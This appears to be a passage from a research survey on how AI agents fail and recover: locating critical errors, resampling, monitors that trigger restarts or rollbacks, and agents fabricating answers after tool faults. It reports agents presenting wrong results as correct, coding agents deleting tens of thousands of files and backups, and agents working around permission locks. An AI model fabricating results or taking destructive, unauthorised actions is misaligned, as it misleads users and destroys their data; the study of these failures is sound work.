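The monitor's alarms were correct 82 percent of the time, but it detected only 18.2 percent of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8 percent when also given the main requirements. Adding the requirements helped most where the agent had neglected one of them, raising detection from 3 to 22 percent. It made little difference for obstacles in the environment, which are visible in the agent's behaviour, where detection rose from 38 to 42 percent.

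The monitor flagged only 3.7 to 8.7 percent of failures before lock-in, partly because of its instructions. It had to judge whether the run had already passed lock-in, so a warning just before that point counted as a mistake, even though such a warning would have been the most useful. Lock-in also depends on what the agent does later, which no monitor can observe in the opening steps. A monitor that looked for uncorrected errors, or estimated the chance of success, might give earlier warnings.

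### Finding the step to correct

Qi and colleagues use the correction test. They say a step contains a decisive error if correcting its action, with the rest of the run also going correctly, would have made the failed run succeed. The critical step is the earliest such step.

Taken literally, this definition covers too many errors. If everything after the replaced step goes right, correcting almost any early mistake leads to success, even a mistake that the agent later fixed itself. The annotation guidelines therefore exclude errors that the agent repaired or that never affected the outcome. The annotators did not correct the step and rerun the agent, so their labels are judgements about what would have happened.

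People often disagree about these judgements in long runs. Three annotators labelled each failed run, helped by drafts from three language models. In customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, their agreement was high (kappa 0.91). In coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, no two annotators chose the same step in 24 of 110 cases. The researchers dropped those cases, and kappa for the remaining 86 was 0.67.

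TrajDebug, a software tool for finding the critical step, first collects errors that it can support with quotations from the run. It then checks whether the agent resolved each one and whether the error left a lasting effect. That effect can be an irreversible change, a mistaken commitment that persists, or a repair that took more than half of the run. A language model chooses the critical step from the errors with lasting effects.

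In the airline booking described earlier, the software identified the fatal error as the agent's plan at step 25 to upgrade only one flight, which was impossible. It did not select the miscalculated fee at step 13, because the agent would still have attempted the impossible upgrade with the correct fee. It also did not select the repeated payment failures after step 33, which resulted from that plan.

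TrajDebug found the exact step in 34.1 percent of cases, averaged over seven sets of runs. The same Qwen model scored 25.7 percent when the researchers simply asked it for the step, and the best of the other models scored 31.3 percent. On the long coding runs, TrajDebug's accuracy was 24.4 percent.

Locating the critical step more accurately added little when the researchers used the diagnoses to help an agent try again. GLM-5.1 solved 78.1 percent of tasks on average at first. Retrying the failed tasks raised this to 88.9 percent with advice from TrajDebug, and to 87.3 percent with advice from a model simply asked to find the critical step. Some of the gain would probably have come from retrying without any advice.

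### Resampling from before and after an error

Resampling replaces a judgement about what would have happened with an experiment. Suppose that a coding agent has failed a task and a researcher suspects step 9. The researcher restores the files and the context as they were just before step 9 and lets the agent continue 20 times, with some randomness in its output. Fourteen of these runs succeed. From just after step 9, three of 20 succeed. The estimated drop is

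$$\Delta = \frac{14}{20} - \frac{3}{20} = 0.70 - 0.15 = 0.55$$

With so few runs, both rates are uncertain. The 95 percent Wilson intervals are 48 to 85 percent before the step and 5 to 36 percent after it, and the 95 percent interval for the drop is about 25 to 73 percentage points. If the step had made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about once in 1,900 experiments (Fisher's exact test, one-sided). The step almost certainly reduced the agent's chances, but the size of the reduction is unclear.

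The error was also not fatal in the strict sense, because the agent still succeeded three times after making it, and one success is enough to show that recovery is possible. Failures alone cannot prove that recovery is impossible, since even 20 failures in 20 attempts would be compatible with a success rate of around 10 percent.

The calculation assumes that the researcher chose step 9 in advance. A researcher who tests every step and reports the largest drop will tend to overestimate its size, because the largest estimate is often large partly by luck. Repeating the test at that step with new runs corrects for this.

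Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, applied a simpler version to written reasoning, using a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, marked where each failed solution first went wrong. More than 85 percent of these points fell in the first 30 percent of the text. The researchers then had the model continue several times from the last valid passage. In more than 20 percent of failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the right answer.

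Those failures came from the path the model happened to take, since it was capable of a better one. But the share of such failures depends on the number of attempts. If each continuation has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23 percent with 5 attempts and 64 percent with 20. The experiment also started continuations only from before the error, so it measures whether the model could have avoided the mistake, not whether it could have recovered from it.

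### Labelled mistakes that changed nothing

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran the full before-and-after test on coding agents. They ran one of the agents, Qwen3.6-27B with thinking turned off, eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times. They could reproduce every step exactly for 47 of these runs, and made an average of 331 continuations per run.

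Four OpenAI models marked the first mistake in each run, using Rahman and colleagues' rules. The researchers tested 95 of the marked steps, running at least 16 continuations on each side of each step.

| Change in the success rate at the marked step | Steps |
|---|---|
| No drop | 64 |
| A drop of less than 20 percentage points | 27 |
| A drop of 20 points or more | 4 |

A human annotator did no better on a small sample, since the success rate did not drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Each of the two GPT-6 models also flagged a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs.

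These results are a strong reason not to assume that a labelled mistake caused a failure, but they don't show that the labels are wrong. With 16 continuations on each side, a real drop of 10 points will often go undetected. About a quarter of the labels also came so late that the agent's chance of success was already close to zero and could hardly fall further.

Resampling compares a step with what the same agent usually does at that point, so it detects unlucky steps but can miss habitual mistakes. If an agent nearly always assumes that a date is in American format, most continuations from before the assumption will make it again. The success rate is then low both before and after the step, and resampling shows no drop, even though correcting the assumption would save the run.

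Many failures may also have no single decisive step. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if one drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and "erosion" otherwise. About two thirds of the labels came from erosion runs. Even the largest drop was hard to identify. In 34 of the 47 runs, the drop that the researchers had selected for extra testing shrank, and another drop, which had been smaller and was unconfirmed, became the largest.

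They had more success in finding a point of no return, which they define as the point from which the upper confidence limit on the agent's success rate stays below 15 percent. Eight failures in eight continuations put the limit at about 25 percent, which is too high, but 16 failures in 16 bring it to 14.5 percent. All 47 runs had such a point. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses only four continuations at each point. A robot with a 25 percent chance of success would fail all four about a third of the time, although the study reduces the risk of wrongly treating this as a point of no return by also requiring near-zero success at every later point it tests.

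### Beliefs, budgets and irreversible acts

An agent's success rate may drop because a false belief persists in its context, because it has too few steps left, or because it has made a change it cannot undo. The drop alone does not show which of these happened. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) similarly separates an agent's beliefs, the state of the world, and spent tokens and time, which no rollback can recover.

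Further resampling can separate the three. In the example above, the agent succeeded in 3 of 20 runs from just after step 9. The researcher could repeat those runs after adding an accurate description of the current situation to the context. If 15 of 20 then succeeded, a false belief was the main problem. The agent in the `cd` run would probably recover this way, since it only needed to know it was in the wrong folder.

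The researcher could also restore the full step limit. Shen and colleagues include this control because a continuation from step 80 of a 100-step run has only 20 steps left, which alone may lower its success rate. If neither change helps, the agent may have done something irreversible, or it may be unable to do the rest of the task.

*Failure as a Process* probably undercounts failures caused by running out of budget, because it excludes runs that timed out or ended abnormally. Many of those runs likely contain long, unsuccessful repair attempts.

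Zhai and colleagues also point out that if an agent takes an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no later steps can fully satisfy the request, however well the agent plans. The only protection is to change the tools beforehand, for instance by adding a way to cancel an action or leaving irreversible steps until last.

In September 2026, news outlets reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged and says it took 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to mishandled junctions, which are folder entries that redirect to other folders. A program that follows a junction while deleting can remove files far outside the folder being cleared.

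Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the agent deleted not only 48,000 files but also data that could have helped to reverse the changes. The agent noticed the error and admitted it ("I broke something", quoted in the Russian title), but this could not bring the files back. In a case like this, the same command can be both the decisive error and the lock-in.

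Whether a deletion can be undone depends on whether the data exists elsewhere. Zhai and colleagues list creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, but list deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. The same command can therefore be reversible or irreversible, and an agent that can reach the backups can make a deletion irreversible by deleting them too. This may have happened in April 2026. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that a coding agent in the program Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026) adds in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a post on a programmers' website, that the agent also deleted the backups.

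Attempts at recovery can do lasting damage. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write blocks of code to control the simulated apps of AppWorld. Sometimes a block fails after some of its actions have already taken effect, and the agent rewrites it and tries again. In an estimated 24.6 percent of these cases, the new attempt did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The user may still be able to undo some of this harm, for example by cancelling a duplicate order, but the agent did not.

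### A proposed law of recoverability

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula for how well agents recover from failed tool calls. It starts from an efficiency score, which combines the share of runs that succeed, $RR$, with their cost in tokens, $C$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$ES = \frac{RR}{1 + 0.5\,C}$$

The formula predicts "regret", which is how much worse a recovery method does than the best possible one. The measure of loss adds up failed steps and token costs, and gives each step 90 percent of the weight of the step before. The proposed law is

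$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{1 - ES}{1 - 0.9} = 10\,(1 - ES)$$

The published results fit it closely:

| Recovery method | Runs that succeeded | Efficiency score | Predicted regret | Observed regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 |
| ToolBench | 61.5% | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 |
| ToolReflect | 69.9% | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| CRITIC | 78.7% | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| FORTIFY | 94.7% | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

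The last row is hard to reconcile with the paper's method. The best possible recovery method is unknown, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the best of the methods they tested. The best method should then have a regret of zero, or close to zero if different methods do best on different tasks. But the lowest regret in the table, FORTIFY's, is 1.87, so the "observed" column may contain total losses instead of regrets. If so, the close fit is less surprising, because the loss and the efficiency score both count failures and costs.

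The derivation has a similar gap. It first relates regret to the failure rate, $1 - RR$, and then replaces this with $1 - ES$ on the grounds that the difference is small. For FORTIFY, ten times the failure rate is 0.53 and ten times $1 - ES$ is 1.86, so the difference makes up most of the prediction. The derivation also contains an unknown constant, which Vuddanti and Chittiprolu absorb into the scale of the score, so at best it predicts a straight line but not its slope.

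The assumptions exclude most of the fatal errors described above. The cost of each step must have an upper limit, tools must fail in the same way throughout, and recovery must not leave lasting changes that affect later steps. The paper identifies memory in the context as breaking the last condition. A false belief that persists for 20 steps also breaks it, and deleting a database breaks it permanently.

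The data come from four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and five recovery methods. They suggest that methods which succeed more often with fewer resources also lose less, but this is close to true by definition, and the data are too limited to establish a law. The formula also doesn't predict whether the agent can still repair a particular error.

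## Letting the agent continue, stepping in or restarting

After an error, the person or harness supervising the run can let the agent continue, give it guidance, roll back some steps or restart the task.

| Choice | Keeps | Gives up | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The context, the files and the agent's chance to fix the error itself | Nothing at first | More steps, and any harm the agent does in them |
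| Give guidance | The context and the files | The agent's own plan, which may have been right | A monitor and a longer context |
| Roll back some steps | The work before the chosen step | All work after it, good or bad | Saved states, or time to replay earlier actions |
| Restart | Only the original task | Everything the agent has learned and changed | The tokens already spent, and repeated exploration |

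Supervisors rarely know in advance that a run will fail, so they usually rely on a monitor to raise an alarm. The monitor is often a small language model that reads the run as it unfolds and estimates the risk of failure. Researchers tend to rate monitors by how accurately they predict failure, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that acting on an alarm will help.

### What an alarm is worth

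Acting on an alarm replaces the flagged run with something else, such as a fresh attempt. The gain in the overall success rate is the probability of an alarm times the difference between the replacement's success rate and the success rate the flagged runs would have had if allowed to continue.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work this out for a restart from the task's original state. Let $q$ be the share of runs that would succeed if left alone, $\tau$ the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, $\varphi$ the share of successful runs that it flags by mistake, and $p$ the chance that a replacement succeeds within the remaining budget. Then

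$$P(\text{alarm}) = (1-q)\tau + q\varphi$$

and the gain is

$$G = P(\text{alarm})\left(p - \frac{q\varphi}{P(\text{alarm})}\right) = (1-q)\tau p - q\varphi(1-p)$$

In the last expression, the first term counts failures that the restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it turns into failures.

Suppose that 50 of 100 runs would fail, and that the alarm is right 90 percent of the time for failing and successful runs alike. It flags 45 failing runs and 5 successful ones, so 10 percent of the flagged runs would have succeeded. The gain is

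$$G = 0.5\,(p - 0.1)$$

With the same alarm accuracy, restarting loses 5 percentage points if replacements never succeed, makes no difference if 10 percent succeed, and gains 35 points if 80 percent succeed.

Even with a perfect alarm, replacing failing runs can raise the success rate by at most $(1-q)p$, where $q$ is the success rate without intervention and $p$ is the chance that a replacement succeeds. If half of the runs would fail and a replacement has a 20 percent chance of success, the limit is 10 percentage points. A late alarm also lowers $p$, because less of the budget remains for the replacement.

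### Alarms that mostly recognise hard tasks

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it on a mixture of tasks can be very misleading. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives an example in which a model solves easy problems 90 percent of the time and hard ones 10 percent of the time, and half of the problems are hard. An alarm that goes off on every hard problem flags 90 percent of the failing runs and 10 percent of the successful ones, which is the accuracy assumed above.

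Restarting gains nothing in this example, because every restart takes place on a hard problem, where the new run has the same 10 percent chance of success as the run it replaced. Setting $p$ to 50 percent, the average success rate across all runs, would give an incorrect estimate of a 20-point gain.

Real monitors seem to behave much like this one. The usual measure of their accuracy is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shi and Assunção tested predictors on seven recent models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Predictors that used the first 20 steps of a run scored about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same problem reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for the problem's difficulty and the model's overall ability, using data from the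 run did not measurably improve the predictions.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested this more directly with 147,002 recorded coding runs, including repeated attempts at the same tasks. After 20,000 tokens, none of their monitors could tell successful from failed attempts at the same task better than chance. In their main collection, the score rose to 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23 percent of the runs were still going.

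They then used the recordings to calculate what would have happened if the harness had restarted some runs at 20,000 tokens, with a fixed limit on total tokens. Continuing solved at least as many tasks with no more tokens in 223 of 224 combinations of agent, limit and restart rule. In 216 of them, it solved more tasks, used fewer tokens, or both. With one SWE-agent setup and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7 percent of the tasks, while restarting the worst-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7 percent and used slightly more tokens.

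This follows from the alarm formula. If a monitor cannot tell attempts at the same task apart, a replacement with a full budget would have about the same chance of success as the flagged run. But the actual replacement has 20,000 fewer tokens and has to explore the project again.

Restarting the runs that the monitor flagged beat restarting the same number of runs at random by up to 1.98 points. Nearly all of this gain came from choosing better tasks to restart, not from choosing worse attempts. A study that compares its monitor only with random restarts can therefore report an improvement even when restarting none of the runs would have scored higher.

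A better monitor might still help, since the monitors in both studies were fairly simple, with at most 0.6 billion parameters. In older repeated runs by two Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 42 percent of the variation in outcomes to differences between attempts by the same model at the same problem. Restarting could fix many of the failures that come from these differences if a monitor detected them early.

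### A cutoff that worked for one model

The simplest rule is to restart any run still unfinished after a fixed number of model calls. Jain and Vedam tested such cutoffs in a study of 194 runs on 19 problems from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In the first stage, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempted seven problems five times, with up to 30 calls per attempt. The researchers then used the recorded runs to calculate what would have happened if they had restarted unfinished runs after 16 calls.

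For Luna, the cutoff appeared to raise the success rate from 82.86 to 85.14 percent, a gain of 2.29 points before rounding. The entire gain comes from one failed attempt. It was still running at call 16, while four of the five attempts at the same problem had succeeded within 14 calls, the number left for a replacement. With seven problems and five attempts at each, that one run contributes

$$\frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{4}{5} \approx 2.29\%$$

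For DeepSeek, the same cutoff lowered the success rate from 68.57 to 26.29 percent. DeepSeek worked more slowly, and many of its solutions came after call 16. The cutoff also did not help Luna on 12 new problems. Seven were so easy that every attempt finished by call 15, and on the other five, the only success in 25 attempts came at call 23.

For each problem and model, Jain and Vedam also compared restarting with continuing at six points in the run. In 103 of these comparisons at least one attempt was still running, but none met their standard of evidence, which required 95 percent confidence across all the comparisons at once. Five attempts per problem were almost certainly too few to meet it. To show by this standard that a success rate is below 10 percent, a researcher would need 90 failures in a row. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether restarts work.

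Restarting makes more sense when a run has already ended early, for instance because the harness stopped it after several invalid tool calls. That run can no longer succeed, and its unused calls can go to a new attempt.

### Restarting with the old edits

A failed coding run may contain a partly correct repair, which an ordinary restart throws away. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps it. FailFast, a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the problem and the last eight steps. Its training data included both the final result and the share of target tests that the code passed at intermediate points. When it raises an alarm, RestartSmart restarts the same model with a clean context and gives it the old edits as an unverified patch, which the agent can inspect, apply or discard.

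On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, while an ordinary restart after the same alarms raised it only to 66.8 percent. The monitor's threshold allowed it to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, and it flagged 38.8 percent of all runs. The first column below is calculated from the published rates.

| What happens to the flagged runs | Flagged runs that succeed | Change in overall success | Extra tokens |
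|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 41% | | |
| Restarted from nothing | 42% | +0.2 points | 18.2% |
| Restarted with the old edits on offer | 55% | +5.2 points | 43.8% |

The first two rows agree with Srinivasan and colleagues' results, since a fresh attempt did about as well as the run it replaced. Letting the agent use its old edits improved the results, mostly in runs the monitor had wrongly stopped. An ordinary restart turned 27.5 percent of those runs into failures, compared with 8.8 percent for a restart with the old edits. This accounts for about three of the five points between the two kinds of restart, and the other two come from repairing more of the runs that would have failed.

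RestartSmart gains 3.0 to 4.0 points with two other models. But its replacement runs get a fresh limit of 100 steps, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues made the original run and its replacement share one budget. Wang and colleagues also leave out methods that run several complete attempts and choose the best, which might use the extra tokens better.

A new context does not seem to help an agent much if it has to build on its own wrong edits, so a restart should probably let it discard them. Jain and Vedam tried clearing Luna's conversation after three invalid tool calls while leaving its changed files in place. None of 20 runs succeeded, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57 percent. The samples are small, and the problems were hard.

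FailFast can also stop runs without replacing them, which is useful if saving money matters more than solving every task. With a stricter threshold that stopped about 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of the tokens across four models.

### How interruption does harm

Stepping in without a restart can also ruin a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on test tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The table shows success rates in percent without the critic and with the undo version, before the researchers adjusted the critic's confidence.

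| Model | HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 53.3 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.0 | 46.7 → 13.3 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

The paper's most prominent result is MiniMax's 26-point drop on HotPotQA. The same model's score fell further on GAIA, although that test has only 30 tasks.

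Like another round of checking an answer, intervention helps only if it rescues more runs than it ruins. If it rescues a share $r$ of the runs that would fail and ruins a share $d$ of the others, the share that would fail, $f$, has to satisfy

$$f > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In ALFWorld most runs failed anyway, so the critic had few successes to ruin. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates on about 50 tasks before turning on a critic. In their ALFWorld trial, they estimated $r$ at 12 percent and $d$ at 56 percent, so the failure rate had to exceed 82 percent for the critic to help, and it was 89 percent. But with so few successes in 50 tasks, the estimate of $d$ is very rough.

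All the harm they traced came from interrupting agents that would have given the right answer within their first two steps. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, one agent immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interruptions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead of English and failed. Another agent had the right answer to a question about which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic objected. The agent began a search, the critic objected to that too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic on, the share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent.

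The critic was also less accurate in use than its test score suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, it interrupted Qwen three or more times on 78 questions, although Qwen alone got only 42 wrong. When Qwen was interrupted equally often but at random, it answered 49 percent of questions correctly, only slightly below the 51 percent it reached with the critic in the same comparison. The study is therefore better evidence against interrupting often than against acting on accurate predictions.

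Even accurate predictions would have brought limited gains. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better answer would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, though this also assumes a perfect judge.

### Predicting which errors the agent will fix

Stepping in is often unnecessary, since agents in ReInBench fixed about half of their desktop errors without help, typically within two steps. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, which predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover on its own. Its input is the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. Classifiers trained on earlier errors each produce a score, and GLM-5.3-Flash makes a separate prediction that changes how much weight each score receives.

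The main measure is Macro-F1. For each of the two outcomes, the F1 score combines precision $P$ (the share of predictions of that outcome that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of its cases that the method finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

| Agent's model | Macro-F1, GLM alone | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Unrecovered errors that ReCoF predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
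| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.0% | 58.9% |

The steps before an error evidently contain some information about whether the agent will fix it. But a supervisor who relied on ReCoF would still fail to step in on about four in ten of the errors that Kimi never fixes. The test was also small, at 238 errors, and the published percentages imply that only 18 of Kimi's errors went unrecovered. ReCoF is also given the step where the error occurred, taken from human-checked labels, whereas a monitor in use would first have to find that step.

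Duan and colleagues did not intervene, so they could not test whether help would have worked on the errors that ReCoF flagged. Guidance may not fix some of the errors that an agent cannot fix alone. The decision to step in also depends on how much harm waiting could do. A supervisor can let an agent that is editing a draft take two or three more steps and then look again. But if the agent's next action may send a payment, even a small chance that it will not notice its error is a good reason to stop it.

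### Guidance for a specific problem

The critic warned agents only that their action might lead to failure. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives more specific help. The system looks for invalid actions, lack of progress, and reasoning that doesn't fit the agent's observations. It returns an invalid action to the agent with the required format. For the other two problems, it diagnoses what is wrong and supplies up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. It saves a new lesson only if the agent's next ten steps indicate that the guidance worked.

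Sentry raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score on WebShop from 0.17 to 0.47 out of 1. It also raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, from 20 to 30 percent.

The strongest evidence comes from 200 points at which Sentry had diagnosed a problem. Ji and colleagues continued each run twice from the same state, once with the guidance and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5 percent of cases with guidance and 33.5 percent without. Its final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. Sentry judged whether the agent had recovered, and human annotators agreed with such judgements about 82 percent of the time. The final scores do not depend on Sentry's judgements.

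The timing of an intervention matters as much as its content. When the researchers had Sentry intervene without first checking whether the agent needed help, the WebShop score fell to 0.14, below the unassisted agent's score. Keeping a fixed set of lessons permanently in the context also lowered the score.

Stronger agents may benefit less from corrective advice. Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 to give coding agents such advice. It raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2 to 52.4 percent but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6 to 63.4 percent.

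A stronger model can still gain a lot when it has room to improve. In *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, Kadu and Krishnan describe a method that adjusts the agent's approach every three steps and diagnoses the cause of failure after five low progress scores in a row. On ALFWorld, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 46.3 to 88.1 percent and Qwen-3-8B's from 35.1 to 75.4 percent. Three other methods using the same amount of computation came within 7 percentage points of the Qwen result, so most of that gain probably does not depend on this particular form of guidance.

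### Rolling back a few steps

Rollback removes the faulty steps but keeps the sound work before them. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, a system in which a second model, called the assistant, reviews the run after each action. If the assistant finds an error, it names the faulty action and explains the problem. The harness then resets the environment, replays the actions before the faulty one and lets the agent continue with the explanation in its context.

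Three rules limit unnecessary rollbacks. The harness ignores the assistant's feedback if the average probability of the feedback's tokens is below a threshold, 0.93 in the main experiments. In household tasks, the assistant doesn't intervene during the first few actions, so that the agent can explore. This precaution is sensible given the harm that early interruptions did on HotPotQA. The harness allows at most six rollbacks per task.

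When the agents acted without written reasoning, GA-Rollback improved all three models tested (8 to 14 billion parameters) on all three kinds of task. Qwen2.5-14B went from 78.3 to 89.6 percent on ALFWorld and from 34.0 to 41.2 percent on WebShop. But when the agents wrote out their reasoning between actions, rollback lowered the success rate in five of the six comparisons on these two benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that the agent's reasoning and the assistant's could conflict.

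Resetting and replaying works in simulations, but with real services a rollback doesn't undo outside effects, and replaying can add to them. Suppose an agent books a hotel room at step 4 and emails a colleague the wrong dates at step 9. If the harness returns to step 8 by replaying the first eight actions, it may book a second room, and the colleague still has the wrong dates.

The harness should therefore restore a saved copy instead of replaying such actions, and add its record of them to the restored context. The agent can then see that the room is already booked and that it still has to send its colleague a correction.

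## What agents report when recovery fails

When recovery fails, the agent can either report the failure or present a wrong result as correct. A plain success rate counts both cases as failures, although only the honest report lets someone else fix the problem.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* therefore scores each run as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication. It counts any final answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value as a fabrication.

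### RetryRealistic

The paper's test bed, RetryRealistic, gives agents real files, databases and shell commands in a disposable folder, along with a local web server that returns fixed data. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. The researchers choose one tool call in each task, and that call fails in one of nine ways the first time the agent makes it. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases have a 50% chance of clearing on a retry, and the other six faults are permanent.

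Four agents attempted the tasks in 2,100 runs with faults. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Agent's model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Stated answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 77% |

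DeepSeek and Haiku had similar success rates, but when Haiku gave an answer, it was wrong almost a quarter of the time, compared with about one time in thirteen for DeepSeek.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
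| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3 percent fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low, because in 101 of those 324 runs the agent never made the target call or the call returned something the software could not degrade. If every fabrication came from the other 223 runs, the rate there would be 56 percent. But the paper gives no rate of wrong answers for its fault-free runs, so some of the answers counted as fabrications may be ordinary mistakes.

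The researchers conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their figures support only a weak version of this claim, since the type of fault explains 6.1 percent of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8 percent.

One reason agents rarely recovered from denied permission was that the harness stopped them from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0 to 4.2 percent. Whether unlocking the file is a good recovery depends on why someone locked it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, includes a test in which working around an access restriction counts as misbehaviour.

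### From a truncated table to a wrong total

One task asks for a company's total revenue, which is $48,750. The agent reads the sales table, but the fault removes half the rows and returns the rest without an error message. The agent treats these rows as the whole table, adds them up and reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

The addition is correct and every number in it came from a tool, but the agent wrongly assumed that it had all the rows. The researchers call this "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. On the two faults that return bad data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8 percent of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Most of these agents were evidently not inventing an answer after many retries.

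In a further experiment, the researchers varied only what the tool returned at the same point of failure. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs when they received partial data, 19.8 percent when they received an empty result and 16.0 percent when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25 percent with partial data to zero with the message that the data was unavailable. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest agent, fell only from 37 to 33 percent.

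Truncation was less dangerous in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions whose answers the model could get only from a tool. The tool always returned something unusable. When prompted to base its answer on the tool's result, the model responded dishonestly to 3.5 percent of truncated results, 23.3 percent of corrupted ones and 45.3 percent of those that showed "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

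The difference is probably due to what the truncation left behind. It removed the one value that the question asked for in the Gemini test, but left rows that could still be added up in the revenue task. The 45.3 percent should also be read with some care, because the paper counts an answer as fabrication even if it only repeats the unusable text as the value. An answer that gives a balance as "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to mislead a user.

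### Why agents that retried fabricated less

The next table covers runs with permanent faults in RetryRealistic, grouped by how often the agent retried a call that had visibly failed.

| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

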